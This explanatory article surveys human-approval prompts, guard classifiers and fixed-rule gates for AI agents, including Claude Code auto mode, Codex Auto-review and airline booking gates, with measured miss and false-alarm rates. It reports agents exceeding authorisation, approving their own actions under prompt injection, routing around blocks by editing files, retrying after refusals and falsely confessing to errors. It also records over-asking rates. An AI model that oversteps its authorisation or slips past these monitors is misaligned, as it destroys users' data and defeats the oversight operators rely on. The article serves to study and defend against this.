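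### Magentic-UI: asking about what can't be undone

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source prototype from Microsoft Research that decides when to ask the user for approval based on whether an action can be undone. The developer labels each type of action in advance as always, possibly or never irreversible. The system always asks before uploading a file, which is always irreversible, but scrolls a page without asking because scrolling never is. Clicking a button may be irreversible, since a button can open a menu or place an order. For actions like this, a language model examines each one and decides whether to ask.

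Twelve people tried the system on tasks such as ordering a pizza. Six thought it was unnecessary to approve an item before it went into the shopping cart. Participants wanted to approve payments, emails and subscriptions, and four asked for a third option besides yes and no so that they could change the plan.

None of 24 attack scenarios succeeded against the default version of the system. An attack that works one time in ten would fail 24 times in a row about 8% of the time, so this is modest evidence. A sandbox and a separate browser also protected the system, and the researchers didn't measure how often real users would have approved the risky actions. When they turned the protections off, prompt injections got the agent to do several damaging things. One was to open its own control page and approve its own actions, so the approval button has to be somewhere the agent can't reach.

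### Safety Sentry: execute, ask or refuse

Magentic-UI leaves the final decision on a risky action to the user. In *SAFETY SENTRY*, Chen, Hu and Wang (2026) trained a small guard model on agent actions in workplace software such as a password manager and a ticketing system. The model, Safety Sentry, also has a "refuse" option for actions that are unacceptable whatever the user wants, so a tired user can't approve them.

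For each action, the guard calculates the probabilities of execute, ask and refuse: p_E, p_A and p_R. It refuses if p_R is at least as high as both of the others. Otherwise it calculates

q = p_E / (p_E + p_A)

and executes the action if q reaches a threshold τ. If not, it asks. With probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, q is 0.625. The best balance between the two kinds of error came at τ = 0.78 for the password manager and 0.38 for the ticketing system, so the guard would ask about this action in the first and execute it in the second.

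Safety Sentry made the right choice for 91% of the test actions. It asked about 5.05% of those it should have executed, and executed 4.96% of those it should have asked about. The best general-purpose model, Claude Opus 4.7, was right 72.7% of the time, with corresponding error rates of 13.5% and 14.8%. Part of that gap is due to training, because only Safety Sentry was trained on examples labelled under the same scheme as the test. On an email service that Chen and colleagues kept out of the training data, its accuracy fell to 85.4% and its rate of unnecessary questions rose to 16.5%. Each check took 1.57 seconds, compared with 3.75 seconds for the agent's own step.

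About a third of the test actions required the user's permission, which is probably a far higher share than in ordinary work. If only 10 of 1,000 actions required it and the rest were safe, the guard would, at the main test's error rates, prompt the user for 50 safe actions and at most 10 that needed permission. At least five in six prompts would then be unnecessary, so users could still learn to click yes out of habit.

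### DelegationBench: measuring both mistakes

An agent can also decide when to ask. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten models on 156 short scenarios in which a model could act, ask for permission, request a missing fact, or refuse. In one pair, the user asks the agent to clean up generated files. The agent proposes moving a thumbnail to the trash in one scenario and deleting it permanently in the other.

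Three computer science students judged what the agent should do. The agent asks too little if it acts when most of them would have held back, and too much if it holds back when most of them would have acted.

| Model | Acted when it should have held back | Held back when it should have acted |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.2% | 29.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 36.5% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.8% | 19.4% |
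| GPT-OSS-20B | 58.8% | 25.8% |

The students agreed only moderately with one another, so some of these "mistakes" are matters of opinion. The models acted 17 to 63 percentage points less often when the action was irreversible. But several of the paired scenarios also differed in other ways, so reversibility may not explain the whole change.

The models were less cautious when they did the task themselves. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask for permission in 47.5% of cases when judging a proposed action, but stopped to ask the user in only 4.2% when carrying out the same tasks with simulated tools. The second setting differed in several ways, including making no mention of permission, so the cause is unclear. Even so, a model's answers about when it would ask are a poor guide to its behaviour during a task. With explicit written rules, the three models that Pochampally tested were right at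 least 97% of the time, which supports telling an agent when to ask rather than relying on its judgement.

### What a person needs to see

In the article that makes auto mode the default, Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. This seems at odds with its experiment, in which the testers added almost nothing to the classifier, but the owner of a system knows things that neither the testers nor a classifier could, such as which database the customers depend on and what the original request meant. A wait of a few minutes is also minor compared with an irreversible loss. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers wanted the agent to check in before it changed critical, production or security-sensitive code.

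The owner's knowledge is useful only if the prompt makes clear what is about to happen. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found uninformative prompts in 31 of the 290 reports it analysed. Typically, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. At PocketOS, a prompt with the following facts would have been much harder to approve by mistake than the bare command:

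| Question | Command alone | Useful prompt |
|---|---|---|
| What will happen? | "volumeDelete" | Deletes the volume and removes its backups from your page |
| What does it affect? | A string of letters and digits | The production database, with customers' bookings |
| Can I undo it? | Not shown | Not by yourself |
| Did I ask for this? | Not shown | Your task was in staging |

These facts would have to come from Railway, because the agent had guessed wrong about what the deletion would affect. *Let the Agent Do It?* similarly suggests that prompts should show whether the user can recover from an action. Wu and colleagues provide some indirect support for showing effects. They found that developers who inspect diffs, which show what changed in the code, were less likely to approve destructive commands without close review, though these developers may simply be more careful.

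A prompt should also ask only one thing. When the agents in Pochampally's test asked a simple permission question and received a plain yes, they went ahead 97.5% of the time, compared with 75% when they had mixed the request for permission with a request for information. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents look for another route after a refusal, so a no has to cover the command's effect as well as the exact command.

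A company that relies on human approval can check whether it works by repeating Anthropic's test on its own staff, who, unlike the paid testers, would be looking at their own systems. It could occasionally replace the text of a prompt with a dangerous command that will never run, and count how many people reject it.

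## Claude Code auto mode and Codex Auto-review: a model that approves another model's actions

In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier replaces routine permission prompts. In Anthropic's experiment, it caught far more dangerous commands than the human testers did. Auto mode began in March 2026 as a research preview on the Team plan, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. A month later, OpenAI released a similar feature, Auto-review, for its coding agent, Codex. The two features differ in which actions they check and how much information the reviewing model receives.

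### A tool call on its way through auto mode

Most tool calls run without reaching the classifier. Calls that can't change anything, such as file reads and text searches, run immediately, as does any call that matches a rule the user wrote. Edits to files inside the project folder also run unchecked, because Anthropic reasons that users can review them later through version control. The classifier judges everything else, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and changes to files elsewhere on the computer.

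The user's own rules could let the most damaging commands skip this check, because many users had allowed any Python program to run. Auto mode therefore suspends such broad rules while it is on, but keeps narrow ones, such as a rule that allows "npm test" to run a project's tests. Anthropic warns in its configuration guide that a narrow rule can still let a destructive argument through, and offers a setting that sends nearly every shell command to the classifier.

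The classifier is a general-purpose Claude model that follows a written policy. It first outputs a single token, yes to block or no to allow, and is instructed to block when in doubt. If the token is no, the action runs. If it is yes, the same model processes the same material again and writes out its reasoning before deciding. Only the final instruction changes between the two passes, so the service can reuse nearly all of the computation from the first pass.

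Constitutional Classifiers++ also sends suspicious cases to a slower check, but its final decision combines the scores from the quick and slow checks. In auto mode, the written reasoning overrides the quick filter.

The policy requires the classifier to judge what an action would do, whatever the command looks like. If the agent writes a script and runs it, the classifier judges the script's contents. In March, the policy had more than 20 default rules on what to block, such as destroying data, weakening security, searching for usable credentials and skipping review on shared systems. By late November 2026, the list in Anthropic's guide to permission modes had more than 40 entries.

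### What the classifier reads

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removes the agent's prose, because the agent might write something like "the user implicitly approved this earlier" and cause the classifier to make a bad decision. It also removes the results of tool calls, so a prompt injection in a web page or file doesn't reach the classifier.

Anthropic tried other combinations of inputs. Adding the agent's prose and the tool results made the classifier do worse on a test set of real dangerous actions. The classifier missed the fewest dangerous actions when it was given only the tool calls, but it then blocked things users had plainly asked for, because its input no longer included their requests.

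If auto mode had been checking the PocketOS agent, which ran in Cursor, the classifier would have received a request for work in staging, followed by a command that sent "volumeDelete" to Railway. Nobody had asked for a deletion, and auto mode's current rules block deleting a resource that holds data unless the agent created it in that session or the user named it. The classifier should therefore have stopped the command, even without evidence that the token came from an unrelated file.

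The decision would have been much harder if the request had been to delete the staging volume. The command would have matched the request, and only the volume's ID would have shown that the command targeted production. The classifier couldn't have distinguished an ID the agent had looked up correctly from one it had guessed wrong, because the classifier doesn't receive the lookup result. Anthropic acknowledges this limitation and accepts it in return for protection against prompt injection.

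Anthropic has since reduced this drawback by giving the classifier some facts that don't come from the agent. Before a command that would discard unsaved changes to a project, Claude Code runs "git status" itself and shows the classifier whether there are any. It also checks whether code is being uploaded to a public or private destination. For many sessions, Anthropic's servers now run the review as part of the agent's own model requests. Anthropic's November description of what the classifier reads covers only the requests that Claude Code itself sends, so the server version may read more or less.

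The agent does read tool results, so an attacker may still take control of it through them. A separate scanner therefore checks each result and adds a warning if the result looks like an attempt to redirect the agent. An attack has to get past this scanner, steer the agent, and produce a tool call that the classifier passes as both safe and requested.

Agents can also delegate part of a job to another agent. The second agent receives its instructions as if they came from the user, so everything in them would look authorised. The classifier therefore checks the instructions before the second agent starts. It also reviews that agent's actions at the end, but a flag at that point only adds a warning to the report.

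### What happens after a block

When the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach without working around the block. A false alarm therefore usually leads to one retry instead of ending the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code returns to asking the user.

In March, a run with no user present ended when it reached either limit. By November, Claude Code still blocked the action but let the agent keep working. That suits an overnight job that has run into false alarms, but it gives an agent that is pursuing something harmful more chances. If each new attempt had an independent 17% chance of passing, the miss rate that Anthropic reported in March, the chance that at least one passed would be 43% after three attempts and 84% after ten. Real attempts are not fully independent, because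 the same model judges each one under the same policy.

A user can lift most blocks by describing the action exactly. For example, a message allowing a force-push, which overwrites a project's shared history with the agent's version, also has to name the branch. Each approval normally covers one action. Some actions, such as sending secrets outside the company, stay blocked whatever the user writes. To do one of these, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

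Users can also set limits in conversation, such as "don't push". The classifier rereads the conversation at each check to find these limits. In a long session, Claude Code condenses older messages to save space, and a limit can be lost in the process. Anthropic recommends a fixed deny rule for anything that must never happen.

Claude Code denies an action if the server returns no verdict, whereas Azure's content filter lets text through unchecked when the filter is down. Denying is the better choice for an agent, since a delayed command usually does less harm than a deleted database.

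### Fewer false alarms, more misses

Anthropic's March results cover three sets of tool calls. The first came from its employees' ordinary work. The second contained "overeager" actions from real sessions, in which Claude was trying to help but went beyond what the user had authorised. An employee had refused these actions or someone had flagged them afterwards. The third consisted of artificial attempts to send data out.

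| | Ordinary calls blocked (10,000) | Overeager actions missed (52) | Artificial data leaks missed (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter and written reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage reads only the calls that the filter flags, so it can't block a call that the filter let through. It cleared about 95% of the false alarms, but also about 11% of the overeager actions that the filter had caught.

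The 17% is probably nine of the 52 actions. With so few actions, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. The 52 also include only actions that somebody noticed, and a classifier may do worse on unnoticed ones.

Suppose an agent makes 10,000 calls and ten of them are dangerous. At these rates, auto mode would block eight of the ten and let about two through. It would also block 40 of the 9,990 harmless calls, so five in six blocks would be false alarms. The quick filter alone would let fewer than one dangerous call through on average but block about 850 harmless ones. For each extra dangerous call it caught, it would block nearly 800 more harmless ones. That is far too many for everyday programming but might be acceptable for an agent that has the password to a production database.

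False alarms also add up over a long session. At a rate of 0.4%, an agent that made 5,000 harmless calls would have about 20 blocked, enough to reach the session limit. Even a session of 26 harmless calls would have about a 10% chance of at least one block. This makes customer reports hard to interpret. About 10% of sessions at the payroll company Gusto included a block, which Anthropic cites as evidence that auto mode is useful, but false alarms alone could produce a figure like that.

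### Permission that doesn't cover the whole action

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as approved by the user. For example, a user asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to shared code), and the agent tries to force-push. The classifier identifies the force-push as dangerous but allows it because the user's request seems to cover it. In other cases, it treated the user's approval of one action as permission for a similar one.

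The policy already warned against this, stating that "clean up my branches" doesn't authorise deleting a whole batch of them, and that anything the agent chooses by itself is unauthorised until the user approves it. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions and found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

A simple rule can't solve the problem, because people don't spell out every step they want done. Someone who asks for a bug fix hasn't listed the files to change or the tests to run, and if the agent needed permission for each, the user would face the same prompts that auto mode is meant to remove. The classifier therefore has to judge which actions a request covers, and two careful people could disagree about that.

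### AmPermBench: when the request is vague

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests auto mode on requests of this kind. Its benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 prompts for four routine jobs: deleting old branches, cancelling a job, restarting a service and clearing out files left by earlier builds. The user's aim is always clear, but the prompts vary in how precisely they identify the target, how much the action could affect and how risky the setting is.

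Claude Code took 253 actions that changed something. Of those that went beyond the user's authorisation, auto mode missed 81.0% (95% interval: 73.8% to 87.4%).

This is partly because 36.8% of the 253 actions were file edits inside the project, which the classifier never checks. When the usual command-line tool was unavailable, the agent often got the same result by editing the files that recorded the system's state. This happened most in the clean-up of build files, where auto mode missed 92.9% of the unauthorised actions. Version control may restore the text of such a file, but it can't reverse what another program did after reading it. A real company would usually have the tool installed, so agents there may edit these files less often.

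The unchecked edits explain less than half of the misses. By the counts in BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a summary of the paper, auto mode missed 115 of 142 unauthorised actions. Of those 115, 51 were unchecked edits and 64 were actions that the classifier reviewed and allowed. The classifier missed 70.3% of the unauthorised actions it reviewed and blocked 31.9% of the authorised ones. Sending every edit to the same classifier would therefore still leave most of the unauthorised actions undetected.

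Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between 81% and Anthropic's 17% to the difference in workload. They wrote their prompts to be ambiguous, and 56% of the resulting actions went too far. A person had recognised Anthropic's overeager actions as wrong, so those were probably clearer cases. The labels are also less certain when the request is vague. A Claude Opus model judged which actions were authorised, with some human checking, and other judges might label some of them differently.

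The errors fit Anthropic's explanation. According to BestHub, the miss rate fell from 94.4% to 77.6% as the actions affected more things, and false alarms rose from 9.2% to 34.8% in riskier settings. The classifier seems to respond more to signs that an action is dangerous than to whether the request allowed it. It did much better in the experiment with human testers, where the commands were clearly dangerous.

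A follow-up suggests that vague requests often lead to harm, which would make the 81% important. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 2,208 prompts, nearly all of them vague in some way, to Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode with no reviewer active. In 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which the agent acted, it changed the wrong thing or did more than the task required. The study doesn't measure how often real users are this vague, but when they are, dangerous calls could be much more common than the ten in 10,000 assumed above.

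### When the command doesn't show what it will do

A command's text doesn't always show what the command will do. For example, "make clean && make" is meant to delete old build files and rebuild the program. But the instructions for "clean" are in a file called a Makefile, and in some projects they may delete the source code instead. Auto mode's classifier can judge a script that the agent wrote during the session, because the contents appear in a tool call, but it doesn't receive the contents of files that already existed.

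Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, tested this with 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking command runs a tool that deletes or overwrites a protected file. They compared six existing systems, including auto mode, and found that 35.3% to 94.1% of the tasks ended in harm, depending on the system.

The paper's own system, Caper, runs the command before deciding whether to approve it. It takes a snapshot of a sandbox with no network connection, runs the command there, and records which files changed, which secrets the command read and which addresses it tried to contact. A language model compares that record with the user's request. If the model approves, the sandbox keeps the result. Otherwise, Caper restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason. With Caper, harm occurred in 7.8% of the tasks. In 102 matching tasks where the tool was harmless, Caper blocked only 1.0%.

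The comparison does not directly measure Anthropic's product, because Wu and colleagues ran auto mode with an OpenAI model as the classifier and a Chinese model, GLM-5.3-Flash, as the agent. They also built the benchmark on which Caper did well, but Caper also had the lowest harm rate on an existing set of 682 tasks, at 6.7% against 14.8% to 21.2% for the others.

Caper builds on GoEX's idea of acting first and reviewing afterwards, but makes the review automatic. Like GoEX, it can't try out an email or a payment without actually sending it.

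### Hardening, and auto mode as the default

Later in 2026, Anthropic had Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, look for weaknesses in auto mode. Apollo inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and showed Anthropic some of the attacks that succeeded. Anthropic then gave the classifier more context, including the checks on unsaved changes and on whether a project is public. Apollo tested the new version on further attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the old one had caught.

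Across all of Apollo's attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The improvement on unseen attacks shows that Anthropic did more than patch the classifier against the examples it had received. Apollo designed the attacks to make the classifier fail, so the 7% doesn't apply to ordinary work. It also doesn't replace the 17%, because Anthropic's August article gives no new result for overeager actions like the original 52.

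Serious unrequested harm occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions under manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is still the best evidence from ordinary work. Harm counted as serious if it scored at least 7 out of 10, where 7 is damage such as deleting rows from a production database. Auto mode had the lower rate at every severity level Anthropic tested.

Users chose their own mode, which weakens the comparison. The article also doesn't say what share of all sessions Anthropic's safety systems flagged in each mode. If they flagged auto mode sessions three times as often, auto mode would have slightly more serious harm per session overall, despite its lower percentage among flagged sessions.

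Anthropic also describes harm that auto mode prevented at the company. In one case, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. In another, it tried to stop processes across about 2,000 groups of running programs, which would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. Both were serious actions by a capable agent doing its assigned work, but these examples don't show how many similar actions auto mode failed to block.

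By late November 2026, auto mode was the default for new interactive Claude Code sessions in the terminal and VS Code on every plan, except for organisations that handle health data under a special configuration. The default classifier that reviews actions was Claude Sonnet 5, which had replaced Sonnet 4.6. In October, Anthropic had announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its other apps on individual and Team plans.

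### Auto-review: checking requests to leave a sandbox

Codex normally works in a sandbox where it can read files, edit certain folders and run local commands without network access. Actions that need more access require approval. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) describe how OpenAI sends those requests to a separate agent instead of a person.

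In an illustration drawn from OpenAI's internal use, the sandbox allowed 9,280 of 10,000 actions, so Auto-review checked only 720. It approved 713 and denied seven. After four of the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times. The proportions depend heavily on the sandbox, because stricter limits send more actions to the reviewer.

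| | Auto mode | Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Runs without review | Reading, edits in the project, calls that match narrow rules | Anything the sandbox allows |
| The reviewer reads | User messages and tool calls | User messages, tool calls and their results, the agent's visible messages |
| Limit on repeated blocks | 3 in a row or 20 in a session | 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews |
| At the limit | Asks the user, if one is present | Ends the agent's turn |

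According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer can also look up missing information, although it rarely does. If the user asked Codex to delete the staging volume, the reviewer could check whether the ID belonged to staging. The disadvantage is that it reads text an attacker may have planted and whatever the agent has written to justify the action, though not the agent's hidden reasoning. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers found ways to mislead it into approving commands, and they don't expect a system of this kind ever to provide firm guarantees.

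Auto-review denied 90.3% of artificial overeager actions in OpenAI's tests. Its 9.7% miss rate looks better than auto mode's 17%, but Anthropic collected its test cases from real sessions, and those may be harder to judge. Auto-review also denied 99.3% of prompt injections that tried to run outside code, steal secrets or upload files. The figure was 90.2% with destructive deletions and data tampering included. Trębacz and colleagues say most of the missed cases were not serious enough to deny. The lower figure is still more relevant to irreversible actions because it includes deletions.

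To measure false alarms, OpenAI looked at requests that users had approved and found that Auto-review also approved 99.1% of them. Users approve almost everything, so Auto-review may have been right to refuse some of the other 0.9%.

None of these tests covers the 9,280 actions that stayed in the sandbox. Codex can delete a day's unsaved work in a folder it is allowed to edit without the command ever going to Auto-review. In auto mode, the same deletion would go to the classifier if the agent used a shell command. A sandbox is better at stopping hidden effects. If a Makefile includes a step that sends a password to an outside server, the sandbox stops it by blocking the network connection, even though nothing in the command looks suspicious.

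Developers can combine model review with a sandbox. Claude Code has a sandbox for shell commands that works alongside auto mode. When both are on, the classifier reviews which network addresses a command may contact. OpenAI uses Auto-review internally as one of several controls. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a mandatory sandbox, a list of approved network destinations, and fixed rules that allow common harmless commands and can block specific dangerous ones.

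Neither the sandbox nor the reviewer would reliably stop a model that hid its aims. Trębacz and colleagues point out that such a model could write a request that looks harmless, or do its damage within the sandbox. They recommend monitoring the agent's reasoning as well. Anthropic similarly says that auto mode's classifier can catch a harmful action with an innocent explanation, but not a harmful plan made up of innocent-looking actions.

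OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review around the end of July 2026. In August, according to *Codex CLI v0.147.0* (2026), Codex gained a command-line option that hands approvals to Auto-review without changing the user's settings file.

### Anthropic's comparison of the two products

Anthropic paid Trajectory Labs to test both products against prompt injection in July 2026. The company prepared 72 scenarios and ran each one ten times, for 720 attempts. An attack counted as successful if it would have caused irreversible harm to a real user, such as financial fraud or the theft of sensitive data.

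| | Successful attacks with no reviewer | With auto mode or Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Recent Claude models in Claude Code | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% |

None of the 720 attacks succeeded against Claude Code with auto mode, while 42 of 720 (5.83%) succeeded against Codex with Auto-review. This result is little evidence of how well auto mode works, because the Claude models resisted nearly all of these attacks without it. Auto-review had many more attacks to stop, and the success rate in Codex was 69% lower with it than without it. Some of that reduction may be due to the sandbox, which was also off in the runs without Auto-review.

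The zero is also less certain than it would be with 720 independent attempts, because each scenario was run ten times. Even if all 720 were independent, the true rate could be as high as about 0.4%. If each scenario counts only once, it could be as high as about 4% for new kinds of attack.

Trajectory Labs kept the scenarios secret from Anthropic and developed the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that was not in the comparison. That should, if anything, have made the test harder for Claude than for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it connected both agents to the same custom browser tool, which lacked the protections in Anthropic's and OpenAI's own browser extensions. GPT-5.6 Sol was more vulnerable in tasks that used the browser, so it might have done better with OpenAI's extension. The test also used the version of Auto-review that OpenAI replaced shortly before Anthropic published the results.

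Willison asked for more independent confirmation. He doubted that any version of auto mode could stop an attack in which a malicious software package looks like a normal part of setting up a project. Outside researchers have since got past auto mode. Willison responded to the announcement by looking for ways to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm, so that less depends on the reviewer's judgement.

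## Airline bookings: fixed rules checked before a record is changed

Auto mode and Auto-review rely on a model's judgement, which can vary between runs and which an attacker can try to influence. Some decisions don't need a model. For example, ordinary code can check whether a customer may cancel an airline ticket by looking up facts such as the cabin class and the time of booking. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) tested such code on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves a simulated customer.

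The agent receives the airline's policy as a written document, but its tools don't enforce that policy. For example, a cancellation tool may check only that the booking exists before marking it as cancelled. In 78% of the failures that occurred without added checks, the final database was wrong but no tool had reported an error, so an operator reading the log would have seen nothing unusual.

### One forbidden cancellation

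Suppose a customer says they booked a flight this morning and want to cancel it. The policy described in *Think Before You Act* (2026) allows cancellation if the customer hasn't flown any part of the trip and at least one of four conditions holds: the customer booked within the last 24 hours, the airline cancelled the flight, the ticket is in business class, or insurance covers the reason. The database shows an uninsured economy ticket booked 312 hours ago, for a flight the airline hasn't cancelled.

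The agent accepts the customer's claim and proposes a call to the cancellation tool with the booking's ID. Before the tool runs, a gate reads the booking, calculates its age and finds that none of the four conditions holds. It rejects the call, leaving the booking unchanged, and returns the reason to the agent, which can explain the refusal to the customer.

In one benchmark task similar to this example, a customer gives a false time to obtain a forbidden cancellation. Agents solved the task in all 16 runs with the gates and in at most one of 16 without them. The customer's story had no effect on the gate because it reads only the proposed call and the database.

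### More correct bookings, and the failures that remained

Reddy and colleagues wrote four gates and compared each blocked call with the benchmark's reference solution. They counted a block as correct if the solution did not include that call.

| Gate | What it blocks | Blocks | Correct blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | Cancellations that the policy forbids | 161 | 161 |
| Read before write | Changes to records the agent hasn't read in the session | 90 | 70 |
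| Baggage | Wrong bag charges and forbidden removals | 42 | 2 |
| Passenger count | Any change to the number of passengers | 9 | 9 |

With GPT-4o mini as the agent, the gates raised the share of successful runs from 29.6% to 42.0%, based on 250 runs without the gates and 250 with them. In a replication with 750 runs of each kind, the share rose from 30.8% to 43.1%. The improvement is therefore unlikely to be luck, but the replication used the same 50 tasks, so it doesn't show that the gates would work as well on new ones. The agent also became more consistent, solving 26% of the tasks in all five runs, up from 8%.

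Most of the gain came from the 26 tasks in which a gate blocked something. Reddy and colleagues credit the cancellation gate with nearly all of the gain, but their evidence is mixed. Removing that gate from a five-gate version lowered success by only two points. Removing any one of the other four raised success by three to six points, so some of them may have done more harm than good.

More than half of the runs still failed. In one task, the agent kept proposing calls that a gate had blocked, and it failed all five times. GPT-5.2, a stronger model, improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to 21 points. It also did worse on three tasks in which gates had blocked its calls.

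This system lets a call through if a gate crashes, to avoid false blocks, whereas Claude Code would deny the call. Gates add little when the tools already enforce the policy. On eight retail tasks with such tools, the agent succeeded in 40 of 64 runs without gates and 37 with them. The drop was largely due to a bug in a gate that blocked corrected retries. An airline that controls its booking tool could therefore put the cancellation rule inside the tool.

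### JevAct: code for the records, a model for the conversation

*Think Before You Act* describes JevAct, in which a language model writes the checks in advance. For each tool that changes a record, the model turns the policy into yes/no questions, a formula that combines the answers, and code that calculates facts such as dates and bag charges. The model wrote 86 questions for the six airline tools, and the developers dropped 17 that raised too many alarms.

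On the airline tasks, JevAct checks only calls that change a record, so searches and ordinary messages go through unchecked. Code checks whatever can be determined from the records. A separate model, Kev-27B, answers questions about the conversation, such as whether the customer confirmed the cancellation. It returns a probability for each answer, and JevAct treats the answer as "no" only if the probability of "yes" is 5% or less.

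JevAct can therefore check things that the gates of Reddy and colleagues don't, but it doesn't always stop a forbidden call. The agent can revise a rejected proposal, and after two rejections its next proposal runs without a check. If an agent proposed the same forbidden cancellation three times, the third attempt would succeed.

The airline results were mixed. The share of tasks solved in all three runs rose for four of six models and fell for two. A single run of each task with GPT-4.1 shows which parts helped:

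| Checks | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 50.0% |
| Questions only | 57.1% |
| Code only | 68.0% |
| Code and questions | 72.0% |
| Every change sent back once, without checking | 50.0% |

The last two kinds of real check differ by only two of the 50 tasks. For another model, gpt-oss-120b, the full system worked only as well as sending back every change once, so the model may simply have benefited from a second attempt.

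The questions also test only whether a call follows the policy, so they can miss a call that doesn't do what the customer asked. Of 101 incorrect calls in the development data, 42 broke none of the rules the questions cover. For example, if a customer has two bookings that are both eligible for cancellation, cancelling the wrong one can still satisfy every eligibility rule.

### Declining to decide

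A check that lacks evidence can abstain instead of guessing. In *Look Before You Leap* (2026), Althoubi tested such checks on shell commands and code edits rather than bookings.

For shell commands, abstaining means letting the command through without a verdict. The checker tests whether the command is well formed, whether the program exists, and whether its options appear in the program's help text. On 9,930 commands, it caught 95.8% of the invalid ones and wrongly flagged 10.0% of the valid ones. All the false alarms came from real options that the checker failed to find in the help text. Abstaining on one ambiguous type of option reduced the false alarm rate to 7.0% without missing any more invalid commands, but the test included no invalid options of that type, so it could not measure how many abstaining would miss.

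A code edit such as "replace lines 40 to 52" is safe only if the file hasn't changed since the agent read it. When the text had moved by one line, edits by line number silently corrupted 99.1% of the files. Althoubi's safer method looks for the code that the agent wants to replace and makes the edit only if it finds a clear match; otherwise it abstains by refusing the edit. It made one silent error in 8,320 trials. But on single edits to altered files, it succeeded only 51% of the time, compared with 98% for a looser method.

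A booking gate could follow the second approach. If the record doesn't show when the customer booked, the gate can refuse the cancellation and pass the case to a person. This delays the customer, but guessing the booking time could lose them the ticket.

### Agents falsely accused of an error

A gate can also require evidence before an agent reverses finished work. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave agents correct work and then falsely blamed it for a later problem. The agents had evidence supporting their work but could not access the facts that would have refuted the accusation.

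In one task, a manager blames an approved security certificate setting for a website fault. GPT-5.6 Sol removed the setting even though it had identified that no replacement was available and that removal would disable secure connections. Three other models given the same evidence kept the setting and requested a check from the certificate provider.

The researchers tried three remedies with GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3, each running in four agent programs. The first was a written rule telling the agent to find new, checkable evidence before reversing verified work. The second was a gate that blocked irreversible actions until the agent cited such evidence or the user confirmed a second time. The third applied the same gate only when the recent conversation showed signs of a false confession or ignored evidence.

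| Remedy | Runs that damaged correct work | Runs with a false confession |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.89% | 39.39% |
| Written rule | 13.15% | 17.26% |
| Gate on irreversible actions | 11.91% | 23.11% |
| Gate activated by warning signs | 10.82% | 18.53% |

With the gate on irreversible actions, the agent still wrongly accepted the blame in nearly a quarter of runs, but it damaged the work in only about one in eight. The written rule prevented almost as much damage without blocking anything. An operator therefore shouldn't credit the whole improvement to enforcement, although a gate still works when the agent ignores its instructions. Every accusation in the test was false, so Mao and colleagues could not measure how often the gate or the rule would delay a justified repair.

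### What the guarantee covers

Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, state the guarantee of a fixed rule as a theorem. The rule is a function that takes a proposed action, its parameters and its context, and returns "allow" or "deny". If the function contains no language model, its code is correct, and every action has to pass through it, then nothing the agent writes can make a denied action run.

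The proof follows almost directly from the assumptions, so the practical difficulty is in meeting them. The rule can be wrong, as with the baggage gate, where 40 of the 42 blocks stopped changes that the reference solution made. It is also hard to close every other route, because an agent may edit the system's files directly, as the AmPermBench tests showed, and a gate on only the usual tool would miss this.

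Even a correct rule that covers every route can allow harm through a series of permitted steps. The airline's policy lets customers cancel business-class tickets. If it also allows upgrades, an agent could upgrade an economy ticket that isn't eligible for cancellation and then cancel it, and both calls would pass the check. A rule based on the cabin class at the time of booking would close this loophole, but someone would have to anticipate the loophole to write that rule. Bhattarai and Vu acknowledge that judging whether an arbitrary series of actions is safe is related to problems that no program can solve in every case.

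### Authority that exists only in messages

Whether an action is allowed can depend on who approved it. A refund, for example, may be allowed only while a manager's delegation is active. If the manager's withdrawal of that delegation is recorded only in an email, a rule that checks the amount and the recipient returns the same result before and after the withdrawal.

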